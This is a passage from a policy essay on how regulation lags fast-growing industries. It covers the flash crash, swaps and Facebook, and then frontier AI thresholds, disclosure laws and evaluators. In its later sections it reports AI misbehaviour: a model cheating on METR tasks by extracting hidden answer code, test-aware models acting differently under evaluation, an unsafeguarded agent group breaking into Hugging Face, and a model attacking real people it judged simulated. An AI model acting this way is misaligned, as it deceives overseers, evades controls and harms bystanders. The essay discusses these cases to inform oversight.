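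That month the SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The old rule required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow Jones index, and a 10 percent fall after 2:30pm did not stop trading. On 6 May the Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest point, at around 2:45pm, so the old rule did not trigger a halt. Under the new rule, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25pm stops all trading for 15 minutes.

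### August 2015 and March 2020

The bands failed their first big test on 24 August 2015. Shares had plunged in China, and many American shares opened late, so traders could not tell what the funds holding them were worth. Some funds' prices fell by a third or more while their holdings fell far less. The exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 funds and shares.

Some of these halts delayed the recovery. Just after the opening, when the bands were twice their usual width, a fund worth $95 that had dropped to $70 could rise 10 percent, to $77, before trading stopped again. If it reopened there, it could rise to about $85 and then to about $93, with a five-minute halt each time. The rule was meant to keep prices near their true value, but it slowed their return to that value because the bands were based on prices from the last few minutes.

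The exchanges and the SEC changed how they set the bands at the opening, coordinated how trading restarts after a halt, and later removed the double width at the opening. In 2019, nine years after the first trial, the SEC made the bands permanent. This process is close to Lindblom's ideal, since each rule produced results within hours and the same people could correct it. They still make repairs. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185, and the New York exchange cancelled those trades too.

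In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide rule stopped trading on four days. Trading was orderly each time it resumed, though prices kept falling for several more days. A pause can help when buyers have briefly disappeared, but it can't change the bad news that is pushing prices down. It can also add to the selling. In January 2016 China introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent and dropped them within a week, partly because investors rushed to sell as the first limit approached.

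### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The CFTC and SEC took nearly five months to produce their joint report explaining less than an hour of trading. A single order could pass through a broker, two exchanges and a dark pool, each with its own records and clock. The agencies' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) had criticised trading data for being neither standardised nor fully automated. In late May 2010 the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that would track every order for a share or an option from start to finish.

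| Correction | Proposed | Began |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for S&P 500 shares | May 2010 | June 2010 |
| Clearer rules on cancelling trades | June 2010 | September 2010 |
| Price bands | April 2011 | April 2013 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | May 2010 | Brokers' reports from June 2020 |

The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 but left the exchanges and FINRA to design the system, and did not approve their plan until November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadline, and a FINRA subsidiary replaced it in 2019.

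By 2025 the database cost about $250 million a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025). That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan, which let exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, but the database kept running. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits the database cost assigned to each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, which represents smaller brokers, have since challenged another SEC order on the database in the same court. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports their challenge.

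Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The American Securities Association called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and in 2026 the SEC permanently stopped collecting personal details for it. The change makes a leak less dangerous but may slow investigators trying to identify who was behind an order.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself, with funding from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would send the agency much the same data as now. The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). In August the SEC's chairman had warned that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Citadel and several exchanges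 support public funding, which would relieve them of the cost, but the database would then depend on Congress for money.

Even a complete audit trail would have missed the beginning of the flash crash, because it doesn't cover futures such as the E-mini. The proposal would also let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. Two firms' records could therefore disagree by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast trader to place and cancel many orders.

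### Why the pauses came quickly

The SEC needed no new law for the trading pauses because it already approved the exchanges' rules. It dealt with only about a dozen exchanges and FINRA, few enough to fit in one meeting. The damage was visible within minutes, and a cent was clearly the wrong price for a share of Accenture. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that evening. Facebook could not reverse the harm in the same way once Kogan had passed on its users' data, and an AI developer cannot do so once others have copied its model.

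The exchanges also wanted the fix, because a five-minute pause did them little harm, while investors who no longer trusted prices might stop trading. The five-second halt in Chicago gave them a working example. Swaps dealers had no such reason to welcome Born's questions in 1998.

The SEC proposed the audit trail in the same month as the trading pauses and had authority over the same exchanges, but the audit trail was delayed. Authority over a small number of exchanges was therefore not enough to make it quick. Unlike the pauses, the audit trail was expensive, technically difficult and a threat to privacy, and the industry had to pay for it. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much of the delay came from the industry's reluctance. The audit trail is also only one case, chosen like the others because of how it turned out.

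The SEC acted quickly after the crash, but regulatory lag starts when the risk appears, and shares had been trading at high speed across many venues for several years before it. Nobody lost a home or a job because Accenture traded at a cent, so waiting for a failure did fairly little harm. Kirilenko and colleagues thought such crashes probably did little to impair the market's ability to move money and risk to where they are wanted.

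### Slower harms

It is harder to tell whether fast trading costs ordinary investors money on normal days. Terrence Duffy, who chaired the Chicago exchange's parent company, told the Senate that high-frequency traders had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, and much research supports this. Kirilenko and colleagues argued that these traders also impose a small cost on all slower traders, which could make other firms less willing to stand ready to buy in a crisis. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill later estimated, from London Stock Exchange data, that races between fast traders cost investors about half a cent on every $100 of shares traded, too little for any single investor to notice. Across the world's stock markets, that would come to roughly $5 billion a year.

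Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure directly how much fast traders cost the firms that stand ready to buy, because the CFTC cut off academics' access to the data after they published their first results. Corrections have also been slower here. In 2022 the SEC proposed making brokers send many small investors' orders to auctions, where more firms could compete to fill them. Large trading firms and many brokers opposed the plan, the two sides disagreed about whether investors would gain, and the SEC withdrew it in 2025.

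## How much an industry grows while its rules are being written

The stock market hardly changed in the five weeks the SEC took to approve trading pauses. Most rules take years, and an industry can grow a great deal in that time. If an activity doubles every T years and a rule takes L years to apply, then

growth during the delay = 2^(L/T)

A market that doubles every two years grows eightfold while officials prepare a six-year rule, because 2^(6/2) is 8. If they finish in four years, it grows only fourfold. The growth depends on the ratio of the rulemaking time to the market's doubling time, so if both are halved, the market still grows by the same factor before the rule is ready.

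The formula assumes steady growth, and it can't show whether the growth does any harm. Both limits matter in the two older cases.

### Swaps and Facebook

The notional amount of privately traded derivatives rose from $80 trillion at the end of 1998 to about $670 trillion in mid-2008, doubling about every 3.1 years. Born asked about clearing houses for swaps nearly fifteen years before the first clearing requirement took effect. The market grew about ninefold in that time. It would have grown 27-fold if it had kept its pre-crisis pace, but it stopped growing after 2008.

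The market value of the contracts, a better measure of risk, grew only about sixfold over the same nine and a half years. Even market value would not have revealed the risk at AIG, whose credit default swaps made up less than 0.1% of the notional total.

Facebook grew from 1 million users at the end of 2004 to 1 billion in the autumn of 2012, doubling ten times, or about once every nine months. The FTC finalized its first privacy order against the company in August 2012, after nearly all of those doublings. Growth then slowed; at the earlier pace, Facebook would have had more users than there were people by early 2015. It reached 3 billion in about 2023, when the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply.

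Myanmar had less than 1 percent of Facebook's users in 2018, so it would have looked unimportant by user count. User counts also didn't reflect the shift from friends' posts to ranked videos, which changed how the product affected people who had joined years earlier.

### Three measures of frontier AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled about every five and a half months. Developers now publish few of these figures, so recent ones are mostly outsiders' estimates. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ widely in what they can do.

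Revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). It was roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025, so it was doubling about every four months. But revenue is an imperfect measure of risk, because it includes harmless products such as accounting assistants and leaves out free models that criminals download to write malware.

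The third measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that the model should complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster lately, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

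| Activity | Doubling time | Growth over a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, notional amount, 1998–2008 | 3.1 years | 3-fold |
| Facebook users, 2004–2012 | just over 9 months | about 85-fold |
| AI training compute | 5.5 months | about 1,900-fold |
| AI task length, slower estimate | 7 months | about 380-fold |
| AI task length, faster estimate | 4 months | about 33,000-fold |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 months | about 33,000-fold |

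The last row is impossible, since at that pace the two companies' revenue would exceed the output of the world economy in about three and a half years. Small differences in the doubling time also change the result enormously over five years, as the two rows for task length show. The formula is more useful for delays of a year or two, and AI can still change a great deal in that time.

### What task length leaves out

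METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the answers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work, because real jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. Task length also doesn't measure harm. A model that can do a month of routine programming may be safer than one that can do an hour's work on a biological weapon.

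The measure is getting less reliable for the most capable models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

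The sharpest criticism uses data from inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended METR's trend with other benchmark scores and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models in early September. OpenAI's data on real work inside the company implied about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. A regulator concerned with AI in ordinary workplaces may therefore have more time than the table suggests. A regulator concerned with hacking probably has less time, because a program can often check whether an attack worked.

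### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, has had one of the longest timetables.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law, with duties that depend on how people use a system |
| December 2022 | National governments add general-purpose models to their draft |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds its own duties for such models |
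| December 2023 | Negotiators agree a text, including a compute threshold |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices apply |

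The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act covered uses such as sorting job applications and had no rules for a model that could do thousands of different things. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. Legislators had not finished the law and could still add rules for such models, so a faster law would have been worse in this respect. OpenAI's first duties under the Act began 32 months after ChatGPT's release. At the usual rate, training compute would have grown about 55-fold in that time.

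The postponement came in a set of amendments called the AI omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Cobalt explains that technical standards, systems for checking compliance and the Commission's own guidelines were not ready. This was a good reason to wait, since companies can't easily comply with a standard that doesn't exist. But part of the delay came from work that had to follow the statute, and a quicker vote would not have shortened that work.

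In the extra 16 months for stand-alone systems, task length would grow about fivefold at the slower rate and sixteenfold at the faster one. Nobody has shown that the harm from recruitment software grows nearly this fast. A better argument against the delay is that systems already in use before the new deadlines can largely escape the duties. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech compares this with finance before 2008, when each year of delay made established business practices harder to undo.

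The same amendments also included a rule that came quickly, a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban took effect, about eleven months after users of Grok, the chatbot on X, flooded the site with such images. As with the flash crash, the harm was obvious and few people defended it, and legislators could add the ban to a bill already in progress.

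### How a compute threshold ages

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California used the same threshold in its law on frontier models.

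The American limit is ten times the European one, and the biggest training runs grow tenfold in about eighteen months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed the European limit in March 2023, nine months before negotiators agreed on it. By mid-2025 the group had counted more than 30 models above that limit. The first model the group thought had passed the American limit, xAI's Grok 3, came out a few weeks after Trump revoked the order that set it.

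A fixed threshold also starts to exclude models it should cover, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a 10^25 model two years later with an eighth of the compute, and the presumption would not apply. Developers can also reduce the training compute they need by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by letting a model use more computation when it answers.

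These two problems call for opposite corrections, so no single threshold can address both for long. Officials should raise the threshold as the industry grows if they want to watch the few most advanced developers, but lower it if they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability.

The European rules are fairly easy to adjust. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not that dangerous. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

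A threshold could rise automatically if it covered, say, any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would keep up with growth much as a percentage capital requirement does, but developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used to tell whether the rule applied to them. It would also not cover small models with dangerous abilities.

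### Whether forecasts can make up for the delay

Legislators could tolerate a long delay if they knew what the industry would look like at the end of it. In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had underestimated it. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

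Todd made some of the errors himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but models reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

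Most forecasters also expected the best models' horizon at 80 percent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. A rule timed to that forecast would have taken effect eight months late. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would quadruple during that delay.

People may forecast better than Todd's results suggest. Epoch AI looked only at predictions for 2025 and found that most were good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62 percent and models scored 82 percent. Todd also notes that forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far, and that his own forecast for AI revenue may prove too high.

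So people may be able to predict a year of progress fairly well, at least on familiar tests. But legislators writing a statute on the AI Act's timetable need forecasts five or six years ahead, and none of these results suggest that anyone can make those reliably.

### Making do with the law there is

Some people think new statutes are the wrong remedy for slow lawmaking. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of fraud, contract and negligence already covers new technology, and that legislators who write special rules tend to guess wrong, entrench large companies and let the rules become outdated. His examples include a Mississippi law that requires social media sites to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state because it could not afford to comply.

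Existing law applies from a product's first day, and it can work fairly quickly. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued that October under ordinary liability law. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims go ahead, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle. That was less than two years after the boy's death, a much shorter time than the AI Act took.

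The older cases are less encouraging. A New Mexico judge penalised Meta over its handling of user data twelve years after Kogan collected it. Legislatures can also override general law, as they did with the 2000 Act on swaps and Section 230, special statutes that each protected an industry from the general law Dickinson wants to rely on. His argument should therefore make people as suspicious of new immunities as of new duties. Lawsuits also mostly follow an injury, which is a serious limit if some injuries are irreversible.

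Broad standards let regulators cover new products without waiting for a legislature to amend the law. Paech wants rules of this kind, based on what an activity does, so that products with the same risks get the same treatment whatever their legal form. But American bank regulators could already act on conduits without new legislation, and they still chose a low capital charge. A standard can also shift the delay from the legislature to the courts, as Australia's "reasonable steps" rule for platforms has done.

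Delegated rules have both the best record and one of the worst. The SEC used the same powers to introduce trading pauses in five weeks and an audit trail that took ten years. The Federal Reserve waited fourteen years to use its mortgage authority properly. Dickinson points out that American agencies must go through so many steps to make a rule that many issue informal guidance instead.

Delegation therefore removes the wait for a statute, which for AI can last several doublings, but the agency may still fail to act. Governments can reduce that risk by requiring the agency to review its rules on set dates and by funding the staff to do it.

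### When the industry speeds itself up

On the figures so far, AI differs from the earlier cases in degree. Its training compute has doubled less than twice as fast as Facebook's user numbers once did, but about seven times as fast as swaps did. One could argue that AI also differs in kind, because it may be shortening the time its own training compute takes to double.

Between August and October 2026, a METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

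Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that such a speed-up would require a much larger one among the researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, reasons in three steps:

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If the extra speed comes from methods alone, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
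- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Cotra thinks that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

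Halving the time an ability takes to double squares the factor by which it grows during a delay in rule-making. Over the 16 months of the AI Act's postponement, an ability that doubles every four months grows 16-fold. If it doubled every two months, it would grow 256-fold. Swaps dealers and Facebook also put their profits into further growth, but neither swaps nor social media did the work of inventing their successors. Officials can also use AI to draft rules faster, but much of the delay comes from consultation, negotiation and lawsuits, which exist to give people time to object.

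Compounding is still a conjecture. The acceleration METR found covers one company over about a year, mostly on tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, in which models also had to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If research depends heavily on the judgement such design requires, progress could slow once AI has taken over the easily checked parts. The evidence is strong enough that governments should not plan on a constant doubling time, but too weak to show that AI is already a different kind of case from the earlier industries.

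It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the details could help other developers move faster.

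## What governments can see of frontier AI

METR could study how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave its team access, which no American law required. Swaps regulators after 2000 and researchers who wanted Facebook's data also depended largely on companies' voluntary cooperation. But officials know more this time, because two American states and the EU passed disclosure laws while the industry was still young, and outsiders can see a good deal of what developers do.

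### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition only covers incidents that involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

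Each company writes its own framework, chooses its own danger thresholds, and can change either if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore works rather like the FTC's settlements with Facebook. It does require companies to make some promises, but it mainly punishes them for breaking those promises or making false statements about them.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card, the document developers usually publish with a new model to describe its abilities and tests. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

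New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the changes cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations can cost $3 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the public cannot request the reports. California also keeps its incident reports confidential but will publish anonymous totals every year.

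New York's financial regulator can write further rules under the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It could therefore correct some weaknesses without waiting for the legislature, much as the CFTC could have changed its swaps exemption before 2000.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and gives officials stronger powers. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

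The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models before release, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

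Government testing of frontier AI in the United States and Britain has so far been voluntary, and neither country's testing institute can force a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar arrangements with developers and has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

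| Arrangement | Binding? | What triggers it | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Yes, through confidential summaries and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The same | Incident reports appear to cover them |
| EU, AI Act | Yes | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Disputed |
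| EU, code of practice | Only a company's choice to sign it is voluntary; the Act behind it binds everyone | The same as the Act | Partly, because risk assessment starts during development |
| US and UK testing agreements | No | The company's consent | Only if the company offers them |

The EU AI Act is unclear about models that a company uses only internally. Most of its duties concern models placed on the EU market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal purposes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

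The American penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $1 million about every five minutes in mid-2026. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that quotes a false safety statement, would probably worry them more than the penalties.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' internal debates. They said that by late 2026 both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. Some believed researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

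These sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the evidence is public. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

Nobody outside the companies can say how wide the gap between their internal and public models is, but a pause in releases could widen it. Suppose a company releases each model six months after it starts using it internally, and the length of task its models can handle doubles every four months. On release day, its newest internal model could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the public one could. If the company then released nothing for a year, that ratio would grow to about 23.

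An internal model can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

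It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but this narrow definition could exclude many near misses in AI.

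SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. These confidential summaries give the state more information than any American agency received about AIG's swaps. But they contain the company's account of its own tests, and the law gives the state no right to examine the model.

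A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so a company that keeps its best model to itself discloses less about it. This matters more because, in the debate Mills describes, some people at the companies want to reserve future models for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a disclosure law could reasonably start from the same assumption. It could require a report once a company first used a model extensively for its own work, even if the company never released it.

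Some proposals address parts of this gap. Narayan suggests that New York could share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). That information would help officials judge how much AI is speeding up its own development.

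### Are evaluators like rating agencies?

Before 2008, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

Evaluators that work for developers as paid contractors have the most in common with rating agencies. The comparison is much weaker for the British and American institutes, which taxpayers fund, and for METR, which relies on donations. METR has not charged companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models.

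Developers' control over access may influence evaluators more than money does. They grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Just as a rating agency that gave a harsh grade could lose the issuer's next deal, an evaluator that embarrasses a developer could lose access to its next model, even if the developer has never paid it. Despite this pressure, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. But the public cannot know what other evaluators left out of their reports to stay on good terms with developers.

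A bad rating could legally stop money market funds from buying a conduit's paper, but most AI evaluations have no such force. In the United States, a bad test result can stop a release only if the company's own framework requires it to hold the model back, and even then the company might release the model anyway and pay the fine. *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before New York's city council in October 2026 and would not commit to automatically blocking any model that had not passed independent tests. The European Commission can restrict a model, but the Act does not require developers to get its approval before releasing one.

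Developers have less reason to pressure evaluators, because evaluators lack power. Issuers wanted AAA ratings because the ratings were worth so much money, whereas a favorable AI evaluation brings little beyond good publicity. Evaluators would come under the most pressure once their results began to matter, as they would if developers had to pass a test before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a new industry body should have up to thirty days to test each model. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

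The Council on Foreign Relations wants money from outside the industry to pay for the standards that define what counts as safe, with companies contributing only to shared testing equipment. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. If these bodies compete for customers, a developer could shop around for a lenient certifier just as issuers shopped for ratings, so the safeguards Ball includes against a race to the bottom would have to be strong.

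An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2030 start date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final version omitted the requirement, as the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows. The auditor would have checked only whether a company followed its own safety protocol, a weakness shared by PwC's reports on Facebook. Still, the state's attorney general would have received a summary from someone other than the company.

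### No agreed unit of risk

A bank examiner can express most risks in dollars. This did not prevent the mistakes of 2008, but supervisors and banks broadly agreed on what they were counting, and a supervisor could add up the exposures of several banks.

AI evaluators measure things such as the share of hacking exercises a model completes or the length of the tasks it can finish. There is no accepted way to convert these results into a probability of serious harm. SB 53 defines the harm it is meant to prevent in terms of deaths and dollars, but lets each company decide what test score would suggest that such harm is possible. Two companies could therefore draw different conclusions from the same result and both comply with the law.

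The measurements are also shaky. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a test stops being informative once models score close to the maximum, and that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Developers update their models almost every week, as Ball notes, so a test result or certificate may not describe the system people are using a month later.

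### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors have previously dealt with products that can detect a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected an official test, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered this by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

AI models can recognise a test without anyone programming them to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Anthropic's own figures show test recognition becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a score from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, based on the model's internal activity as well as what it wrote. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the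 model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. The missing information could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tests, and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 percent of them, it misbehaves in 3.3 percent of the rest, which is not much worse than the headline figure. If it recognises 95 percent, it misbehaves in 40 percent of the rest. The same reassuring result could come from a fairly safe model or a very dangerous one.

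Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

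A developer might therefore be wrong to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Examining how models behave in ordinary use would also help, as with Volkswagen's cars, but developers hold most of the records of that use.

### What outsiders can see anyway

Regulators in 2007 would have had to look into hundreds of conduits, many of them little more than a legal name and a list of assets, whereas only a handful of companies train the largest AI models. Ball argues that this makes frontier development fairly easy for regulators to track without a large expansion of government. He would regulate the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally. This is a sensible answer to the problem of release-based rules, and it suits an industry where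 the models change faster than the companies that make them.

Frontier companies also need huge data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite photographs and building permits. An agency could use the same methods to see which companies will soon have enough computing power for a much larger model, but it could not tell from a photograph whether a company was using a data centre to train that model or to answer customers' questions.

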